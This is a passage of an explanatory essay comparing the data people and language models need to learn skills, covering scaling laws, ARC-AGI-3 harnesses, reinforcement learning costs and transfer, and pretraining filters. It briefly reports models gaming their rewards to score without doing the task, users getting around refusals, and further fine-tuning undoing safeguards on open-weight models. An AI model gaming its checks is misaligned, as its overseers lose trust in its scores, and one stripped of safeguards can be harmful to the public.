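N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so D is the P of a language model. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

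The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore raise N by 1% only by lowering D by about 1%. At the best split, called compute-optimal, a small exchange of this kind no longer changes the loss, which means that

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The second term of the loss is then b/a times the third, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b.

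Now suppose the developer could have as many weights as she liked. The second term would vanish. To end up with the same loss as before, she could let the third term grow until it equals the old sum, by using a smaller amount of data D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

Cancelling B and rearranging gives the greatest possible saving:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The answer depends on the fitted constants, which are in some dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the original results from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Besiroglu's team excluded five outliers from their main fit, then repeated the fit with the outliers included. The last column below uses the same formula with 20 times as many weights instead of unlimited weights.

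| Fit | a | b | Data saved with unlimited weights | Data saved with 20 times the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 0.345 | 0.452 | 6.4-fold | 3.9-fold |

Patel makes this argument in words and gives a factor of about 10, which is slightly high but doesn't change his conclusion. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, a model with unlimited weights would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the same loss. That is still more than 900 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

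The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, but developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. For such a model, the shortage of weights accounts for more of the loss, so adding weights would save more data. With the corrected constants, the maximum saving is about 29-fold for a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size. That is well above 7-fold but far below the 50,000-fold gap.

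The larger assumption is that the formula still holds far outside the range of models it was fitted to. Those had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A learner with 100 trillion weights and 200 million tokens has one token for every 500,000 weights. The five outliers, the only runs the formula fitted badly, had the fewest tokens per weight, less than one for every two weights. Their losses were higher than the formula predicted. Nobody knows why, but if the pattern continued, extra weights would save even less data than the formula predicts.

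*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the law for limited data that leads to the same conclusion, since weights beyond those the data can use count for less. The two terms may also affect each other. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that links them, and on one large set of training runs its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on such laws and concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. So the 7 in the table is a rough guide to what the formula implies and a much weaker one to what a brain-sized network would do.

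Another problem is that the formula gives the data needed to reach a certain loss in predicting text, and Knoche mentions that language models were already better at this than people by 2022. A person who has taken in 200 million words has gained a different kind of competence, which the formula doesn't measure, rather than reaching Chinchilla's loss on less data. The formula can still count against the idea that size alone accounts for the human advantage, because increasing a model's size reduces the data it needs by so little in the one setting where researchers have measured this. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", which is plausible, but we can't work out the shape of that curve from a law fitted to one kind of network.

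### What a person brings to a new game

Many well-known comparisons count one side's data in full and the other's only at the margin. Knoche gives the example of StarCraft II, a strategy game that a person can play competitively after less than a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then from about 13,300 years of play against itself. The person's year is only her m, because it leaves out a childhood of seeing objects move and people compete. AlphaStar started from random weights, so its total includes everything it had to learn about the game's world.

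In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much of a player's speed comes from such earlier learning. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then made versions that worked the same way but looked different, so that what players already knew no longer helped. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

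| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | about 20 | 40 |

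In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The eleven-fold increase in time is good evidence that people's quick learning depends on what they already know. It doesn't show how a person with no earlier learning would do, because players of the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves a character left. When the researchers turned gravity sideways or reversed the keys in the original game, the time rose to about three minutes in each case.

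The comparison with a machine is weaker, because the full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time. Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game, which 40 people finished in about 3,000 key presses. Another 40 people needed 6,500 in a version whose pictures gave no hints. A reinforcement learning program, built to seek out unfamiliar situations, took about 4 million in both versions. Removing the hints reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Nobody tested people on the small game with every cue hidden, but if that slowed them eleven-fold there too, they would need about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. On these figures, the visual cues explain part of the gap with this program, but a large part remains unexplained.

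### Is most of the gap an unequal comparison?

Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair. Besides pretraining and the senses, he points to newer learning programs that learn more from each attempt. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game works and uses it to plan and simulate further play. After two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, with no earlier training, it beat the human reference score on 15.

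This comparison favours the human, since the program starts with no prior knowledge, yet the program wins more often than not. But on *Private Eye*, a game with rare rewards, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people, and on nine of the 26 games people beat every program of this kind that Knoche compared. Most of these nine games require a lot of exploration before any reward, so prior knowledge of doors, mazes and monsters is especially useful. The two hours also exclude the play that the program simulates internally, and Byrnes had objected to the same omission in the case of AlphaZero.

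The comparison is also unequal for self-driving cars because their networks have to be small. The network that steers a Tesla must fit on the car's own computer, whose 16 gigabytes of memory have room for about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. A network that small needs more data to reach the same standard, and under the scaling formula, this is where adding weights saves the most data. Knoche also notes that developers have had little reason to use less text. Repeating a corpus up to four times works almost as well as collecting four times as much, but collecting more has usually been cheaper.

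Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's whole training record, but he argued that people still do better when their earlier experience is counted. He wrote that no known learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of practice in real cars. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

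Knoche made some concessions in his answer. He thought it about 60% likely that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. He also accepted that researchers still lack a few ideas about how to train a general model of the world and keep learning from it. He expected those ideas to resemble current methods and to need more computation.

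Byrnes has the stronger case about existing systems. Even Knoche's forecast gives the machine two years of driving, compared with the teenager's thirty hours. But nobody has run the experiment Byrnes describes on a system close to the size of a brain, so the lack of a result is weak evidence about what a sufficiently large system could do. Both expect the missing piece to involve learning a model of the world and planning with it. They disagree mainly about whether the resulting system would need far more computing power than today's systems or far less.

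When all the language data behind a skill is counted for both, people need much less than models, and none of the adjustments comes close to removing the difference. Including sensory data could give people the larger total, but only if raw signals from the eye are counted the same way as text. The evidence from blind and deafblind people makes that hard to accept.

### The same eight sentences for people and models

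The data needed to add a skill is easier to compare, because an experimenter can give a person and a model the same new material. Simon Jerome Han and James McClelland did this at Stanford in 2025 in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*. The material was an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. The people first had to show that they knew who all five were, so both groups started with relevant knowledge, but neither could already know the ranking.

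Each learner had to judge eight statements true or false, all of them comparing only neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln was better than Einstein". The 72 people went through the statements 20 times, learning after each answer whether it was right. They did arithmetic problems at intervals so that they couldn't hold the answers in mind. The researchers fine-tuned three language models with 67 to 70 billion weights on the same statements, going through them 75 times. They also tried putting the statements and their answers in the prompt.

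A test of 40 statements then covered every pair. Some statements reversed one from the lesson (if A is better than B, B is worse than A), and others required combining several of them.

| | People | Fine-tuned models | Models with the statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% in the lesson | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Test score, Einstein ranked above Presley | 90% | 79% | – |
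| Test score, Presley ranked above Einstein | 86% | 73% | – |

People needed less than a third as many repetitions as the fine-tuned models. The scores understate the difference in understanding, because the fine-tuned models answered every statement from the lesson correctly but did no better than chance when the names were swapped. They had memorised the sentences without learning the order. When the statements were in the prompt instead, the models learned faster than people and scored higher on the test than the fine-tuned models, but still lower than people.

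It is debatable which of these comparisons is equal. A person has to answer from memory, as a fine-tuned model does. The model with all the material in its prompt learned fastest in this experiment, but it had the least to remember because it could consult the material while answering.

Many of the people had turned the eight statements into a single ordered list and consulted it during the test, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the rest. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models such a list in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. It also reached a human level when they gave it just the statements needed for each question. The models could use a good summary of the lesson but hadn't made one themselves.

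Several details limit how far the result generalizes. The researchers excluded the test scores of 18 of the 72 people, who hadn't learned the lesson well enough, so the human figures describe only successful learners. They also fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation, which did so badly on Cowling's robot arm, and they say that the learning speeds depend on the settings they chose. The models were well behind the best available even in 2025. The experiment is best read as measuring one way of updating a model, and another might need fewer repetitions.

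People and networks can also respond to data in similar ways even when they need different amounts of it. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and some very small transformers to match pictures with numbers. A learner could memorise the number for each picture or notice that the right number always stood three places clockwise from a copy of the picture. People who practised on varied pictures learned the rule and scored 86% on new ones. Those who saw mostly the same few pictures scored 17% on new ones but 97% on the ones they had memorised. The transformers followed the same pattern.

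The order of the examples mattered only to people, who did better when the varied ones came early. Shuffling the examples, as is usual in training a network, may therefore make people look less efficient than they would be with a good teacher.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is the most direct attempt to compare models with people by how much additional experience each needs to learn a new skill. It consists of 135 small video games with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. She has to work out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has several levels that build on what she has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

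The score depends on how many actions players take the first time they play a game. An action is anything that changes the game, so thinking doesn't count against people or models. Let h be the number of actions in the human reference for a level and s the number the model takes. The model's credit for that level is (h/s)², with h/s capped at 1.15. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error. If the reference is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 gets full credit, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%, at which point the test stops it.

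Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40% on that game.

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished it and used someone near the middle as the human reference, so those who got stuck don't affect the count. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one, so an average person would score below 100%. The reference was originally stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was the second-best of the ten in March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. After the April revision made the middle player the reference, the same model scored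 0.50%.

Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra had scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each new grid and passes its chosen action back to the game. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the older parts when the record grows too long.

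The better score also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, apparently because the model didn't have to work things out again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter version used 49% fewer tokens on the runs solved with both harnesses. It still scored 96.7% with the model's reasoning setting turned off, so most of the difference between the two published scores came from memory. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model in July, when it turned on one setting that kept the model's reasoning and another that condensed it (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

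The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions. The 99.9% is more defensible for comparing it with people, because a person doesn't forget her reasoning after each key press. However, a harness could contain solutions that its human designers worked out, and the score would then credit their learning to the model. ARC Prize saw this with Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a harness made by researchers and stayed at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers and rejects anything built for the test. By that standard, keeping the model's own reasoning is acceptable.

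ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This must refer to the adapter runs, since a model that did so well on nearly every level couldn't score as low as 62.7%. On this test, then, the best model needs about as many actions as a person for each new game, or fewer. Frontier models had scored below 1% in the spring, so the launch results are too outdated to show that models can't learn new tasks efficiently.

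The count of actions begins when the model first sees a game and leaves out any practice on similar games during training. The foundation believes such practice inflated scores on the two earlier versions of the test. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of colours, although its prompt didn't mention the test or the numbering.

The same doubt applies to the recent gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, after the format of the new test was public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did very well on a game with common rules but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training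 on this kind of puzzle game, though his test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Astra came out later still, and its action count can't rule out the same explanation. If developers did train these models on thousands of similar puzzles, that practice belongs in m for the whole family of games, even if the model needs few actions in the next one.

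## Skills that take a great deal of data even after pretraining

Developers buy large amounts of practice material for their models, and not just puzzles. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this trade as the basis for his strongest argument against counting only the examples added after pretraining. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or draft market research, and developers train models on the results. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts, and that the model then attempts every task hundreds to thousands of times. A student, by comparison, might try a textbook problem once or twice. He argues that a pretrained model, unlike an educated person, needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

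If he is right, m is large for many skills people will pay for, so the dozen examples in a GPT-3 prompt are a poor guide to it.

### How a model learns from attempts

In reinforcement learning, the developer starts with a task, which consists of an instruction and a check. The instruction might be to fix a bug, and the check might run the program's tests. If there are no tests to run, another language model can grade the result against a list of criteria. The model being trained works on the task inside an environment, which is the software it can act on, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website.

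The model's attempts at the same task differ because it chooses each token partly at random, and the training algorithm compares the scores that the check gives them. In group relative policy optimization, the method behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and, according to SemiAnalysis, the open-source standard, each attempt gets a weight

A = (r − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

where r is its own score. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The successes each get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, and goes on to other tasks.

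If all 16 attempts get the same score, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need tasks that the model sometimes solves. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people who build or use such tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 2%, the chance is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128.

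Pretraining largely determines how often a model succeeds when reinforcement learning begins. The DeepSeek researchers note that their base model had read a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would need about a million attempts to get its first success. When success is that rare, a developer usually pays people to write demonstrations and fine-tunes the model on them before starting reinforcement learning.

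The check also doesn't show which part of an attempt mattered, whereas a student who gets back a marked proof can see which line went wrong. If a successful attempt includes useless steps, the update reinforces those too, and it takes many other attempts to average out the mistake.

Patel's claim that developers need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field is too strong. The DeepSeek team trained R1-Zero without any human-written solutions, and it answered 77.9% of the questions correctly in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The team concluded that the model needed hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But they found no reliable check for tasks like writing. For those tasks they used human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps, because a model trained for longer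 may find ways to score well without doing the task.

### One skill, counted three ways

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describe a simulated support desk they built for an online computer parts shop. It has more than 2,500 records, which a model can search with 23 tools, and experts wrote the tasks and marking criteria. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 attempts at each task. After training, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 tasks it hadn't trained on, up from 25.4% before.

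Mehta and colleagues don't report how many tokens this took. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) puts the average for demanding tasks at about 100,000 tokens per attempt. Support tasks may need fewer, so the last row of the table is a rough estimate.

| What is counted | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by people | 1,000 | A long course of exercises |
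| Attempts by the model | 16,000 | A student might make 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Tokens in those attempts | 1.6 billion | 8 times the words a person takes in by adulthood |

The model seems to learn like a slow student if we count tasks, but far less efficiently than a person if we count tokens. Even so, 1.6 billion tokens is only about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model.

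The number of tasks indicates how much work people have to do, and the number of tokens indicates who can afford the training. A measure of sample efficiency has to include the model's attempts, since the model learns from them. That makes m about 1.6 billion tokens, or 800,000 times a full GPT-3 prompt. If GLM 4.6 read as much text as DeepSeek's model, and 10,000 skills share that text, each skill's share of the pretraining is 1.48 billion tokens, slightly less than m. Adding m gives an amortized share of about 3.1 billion tokens. The marginal data, m, makes up about half of this, whereas for a skill learned from a prompt it was a tiny fraction.

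The number of attempts also depends on the developer's computing budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, calculate the total as attempts per problem × problems per batch × number of updates. They found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the computing budget, so a large count doesn't prove that the model needed them all. Mehta and colleagues used 16 per task, while an estimate quoted in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog is 100 to 1,000 for a hard programming task. Patel's "hundreds to thousands" describes the upper part of this range.

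After training on 1,000 tasks, the model still failed nearly two-thirds of the test under a strict marking rule, so the m for a dependable support agent could be far larger. The experiment included no people trained on the same tasks, so it gives no ratio between people and models.

### The price of a skill

Much of the human work in building a task goes into making sure it is graded correctly. Mechanize, the company where Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work, sells programming tasks to AI developers and assigns each task to a single engineer. The engineer thinks of something that current models fail at, writes an automatic grader for it, and studies many failed attempts to make sure the model is at fault and not the grader. This typically takes about a week, most of it spent on quality assurance. At that pace, one engineer would need about twenty years to make 1,000 tasks.

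Most tasks are probably cheaper than that. The people Barber and Denain interviewed generally put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though a task can occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much.

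At $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,000 support tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. The attempts would cost about $24,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price that Erdil and colleagues use, so human work would account for nearly all the cost of the skill. But Erdil and colleagues expected frontier developers to make 64 attempts at each task in each of five training runs, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. The computation would then cost $2,400 per task, or $2.4 million for 1,000 tasks, which is more than the tasks themselves would cost. There is reason to treat this forecast with caution, because Erdil and colleagues sell expensive tasks and were arguing that developers should buy them.

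Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At these prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if the environments themselves cost nothing. That would be enough for 500 to 5,000 skills at 1,000 tasks each. Barber and Denain compare the reported spending with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

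Dwarkesh Patel's comparison with a student is not quite equal, because he counts the experts who write the model's exercises but not the people who wrote and tested the student's textbook. His argument then rests on the student needing fewer attempts and, usually, fewer exercises. One reader who replied to his essay concluded that if each skill needs hundreds of experts, the supply of experts could limit progress more than the supply of chips.

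Some of this spending raises test scores more than general ability. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, laboratories commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks almost identical to a public test but isn't copied from it. This is almost literally what Chollet meant by "buying" skill.

### How much information an attempt provides

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little a model can learn from each attempt in reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Identifying one token in a large vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess most of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training.

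A check that only passes or fails an attempt provides at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt was. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, or a millionth of a bit per token for one of a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for the length of long programming tasks. Pretraining therefore provides tens of thousands to millions of times as much information per token.

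The limit of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. In general, the information in a pass or fail is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 2%, H is about 0.14 bits, because failure is almost certain and so reveals little. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point by splitting the information gained per unit of computation into two factors, samples per unit and bits per sample. In reinforcement learning, both are low for most of training.

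By Ord's estimate, the support-desk model learned surprisingly efficiently. With a simple pass or fail, its 16,000 attempts could provide at most 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 tokens of ordinary text. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit, which raises the limit. If each task had ten equally weighted criteria, a score could take eleven values and carry up to 3.5 bits, for a total of about 7 kilobytes. The model improved by 11 percentage points with only a few kilobytes of marks, though it also read the shop's records while working. So few marks can't hold much of a skill, so most of it must have been in the model already, and training mainly made the model use it more often.

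Ord warns that his figures are upper limits and that a bit can be more useful in one place than another. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, which rarely matters.

Epoch AI has replied to Ord, but on a different claim. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models: more reinforcement learning, or more tokens to think with when answering. On a mathematics test, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first would take two such increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

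Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the figure of 10,000 relies on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Training methods have also improved since those models, and in one smaller comparison a better method had more than twice the slope. These are good reasons to distrust the figure, but they don't affect the estimate of bits per attempt, because a better algorithm can use more of the information in a pass-or-fail score but can't add to it.

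### Does the practice carry over to new skills?

The amount of data each skill takes would matter less if it fell with each new skill. GPT-3 learned to translate and solve anagrams by predicting varied text, without separate training for either. Researchers hope that practice in enough varied environments will have the same effect, so that models can learn later skills from only a few tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for building more environments with different rules, but acknowledges that the performance of today's models often collapses when the rules change.

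Tom Reed doubts that this will work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) takes Mechanize's week of work for each failure as a sign that developers are adding skills one at a time. He argues that if reinforcement learning generalised widely, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. Ord suspects the same for a different reason. He thinks that because each attempt provides little information, training makes a model much better at the tasks it practises but only slightly better at others. A program that DeepMind had trained on one Atari game was usually harder to train on another.

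*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one environment and evaluating them in four others. These are the changes for the larger model, in percentage points.

| Environment used for training | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
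| Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in environments where it had trained and 3.4 points in others. Training carried over very well within an environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the model improved by 60 points on hard ones. It had apparently learned to use that shop's pages and buttons more than to pursue a goal in unfamiliar software. Training on several environments, together or one after another, gave better overall results.

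Mehta and colleagues found much more transfer. After training on the support desk, GLM 4.6's score rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across 32 programs, many of them far from customer support. This gain is more than half as large as the one at the support desk itself. The model is about 50 times larger than Xi's and started with greater general ability, which may explain the difference. But Surge sells the environments, and its researchers tested only one model after one training run.

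Which skill the model practises also matters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four subjects by the accuracy that could be guaranteed statistically. When a model practised one subject and was tested on another, its guaranteed accuracy beat the base model's in nine of the twelve pairings. Practising mathematics helped with every other subject, by up to 25.9 points, while practising database queries lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by 4 points. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics doesn't transfer well to other abilities. Both can be true if mathematics helps a model reason towards an answer but not operate a spreadsheet or a website.

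The scoring method also affects transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the number of training prompts fixed and varied the subject and the type of reward. Training on open-ended conversation, with a model scoring the answers, also greatly improved reasoning and programming. Training on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning but helped conversation much less. DeepSeek had similarly found that reasoning practice only marginally improved performance on general-purpose tasks.

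Three other experiments offer some support for the hope:

- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model that trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics, which it hadn't practised, than one that trained on 25,000 real programming problems.
- The *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) team trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. It gained 14.2 points there and between 5 and 11.8 points in three other settings. The other gains appeared within ten updates, so the model may partly have been learning what a prediction task asks for.
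- Microsoft (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on twelve environments and raised its average score from 36.5% to 67.1%. Practice with one kind of on-screen control carried over to other kinds. But shallow copies of websites lowered its score on a real site from 80% to 75%, while detailed ones raised it to 85%.

Reinforcement learning on one task improves performance on others more than Reed's image of separate patches suggests, but the gains are uneven and usually much smaller than on the practised task. Variety and quality seem to help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disagrees with Reed on most other points, but also describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as fairly limited.

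Most of these experiments, however, test a new skill before the model has practised it, and don't measure whether the model then needs fewer tasks to become good at the skill. A model with earlier reinforcement learning could start no better than one without it and still need only half as many tasks to learn the skill. A developer could check this with the comparison that Hernandez and colleagues used for Python, training one model with earlier reinforcement learning and one without, and counting the tasks each needs to reach the same score.

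GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came after Reed's essay, may be an example of such learning. But if they came from practice on similar games, they would show transfer only within one family of tasks, and Xi and colleagues had already found that kind of transfer to be strong.

### When there is no data to learn from

Reed also argues that for most tasks, the data a model would need for practice doesn't exist, and no improvement in learning efficiency, even to human level, helps "if the sum of relevant data is 0". There is plenty of text about raising money for a company or negotiating with a militia, but it consists of advice and commentary and doesn't record the steps someone took and what happened next. Code is the exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions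 of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other skills are in that position now.

The Kalamang experiment gives this some support, since the model gained much more from examples of translation than from explanations of the grammar. But Reed's own examples are mostly impressions. For example, he says Claude isn't very good at the card game Dominion because it learned in training to write advice that looks good rather than advice that wins, but he doesn't report any games.

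A skill is out of reach when m is larger than the amount of data available. Better learning methods reduce m, but Reed argues that they don't increase the available data. He doesn't think simulation can supply the missing data either. Training in a simulation requires a way to check whether the model is improving, and checks are unreliable even for programming. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic check accepted. Simulating a market would require knowing how millions of people will respond to a product, which nobody knows until someone offers it to them. He concludes that AI companies can get the data only by putting their models to work in the economy.

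Forethought, a research organisation, replied in September. It accepts that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but points out that AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. It argues that if automated researchers discovered a method as efficient as human learning, they could develop it on digital tasks and then apply it to new jobs. The method would need only as much data as a person learns from, and people could collect that quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide over 300 years of experience of that job.

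This answers the claim that the data doesn't exist, because the data doesn't have to be written down already. Reed anticipated part of this reply in a footnote to the forum copy of his essay, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. He accepts that a company could hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but says that progress would then depend on slow and expensive involvement in the real world. Recordings would also suit some jobs better than others. Four months of video would cover many routine accounting tasks but few negotiations that take years, and it wouldn't show what would have happened if the negotiator had made a different offer.

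Both sides therefore expect a model to need data from real work, but they disagree about how much and how soon. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI could automate most work within a year of a burst of progress in AI research. It considers that companies may refuse to share their records, but expects most to share them once a competitor does.

Forethought's case depends on a learning method that nobody has built yet. Reed asks how automated researchers could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing it on mathematics and programming, then checking whether it also works on accounting software, online games and old government computer systems. Success there would be good evidence that the method is general, but these tests wouldn't cover Reed's hardest cases, in which the result depends on how other people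 respond.

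## Skills whose training data was left out

Reed was writing about data that doesn't exist, but sometimes a developer removes existing data from the training set. Ordinary web text contains material that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and a model that never trains on this material may never learn to help with either task.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. The weakness matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid earlier safeguards of this kind.

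*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that now filter their pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers' statements about this filtering and found no precise details of what the developers had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. A filter may not cover weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal details and explicit content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

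A filter's effect depends partly on how long it delays the skill, since the model may work out some of the skill from the remaining text as it improves. It also depends on how much data someone would need to train the skill into the model later.

### Withholding the target while keeping the text

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, a preprint from November, measured both quantities on skills that are harmless and easy to score. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights in five domains:

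| Domain | Example of a withheld skill |
|---|---|
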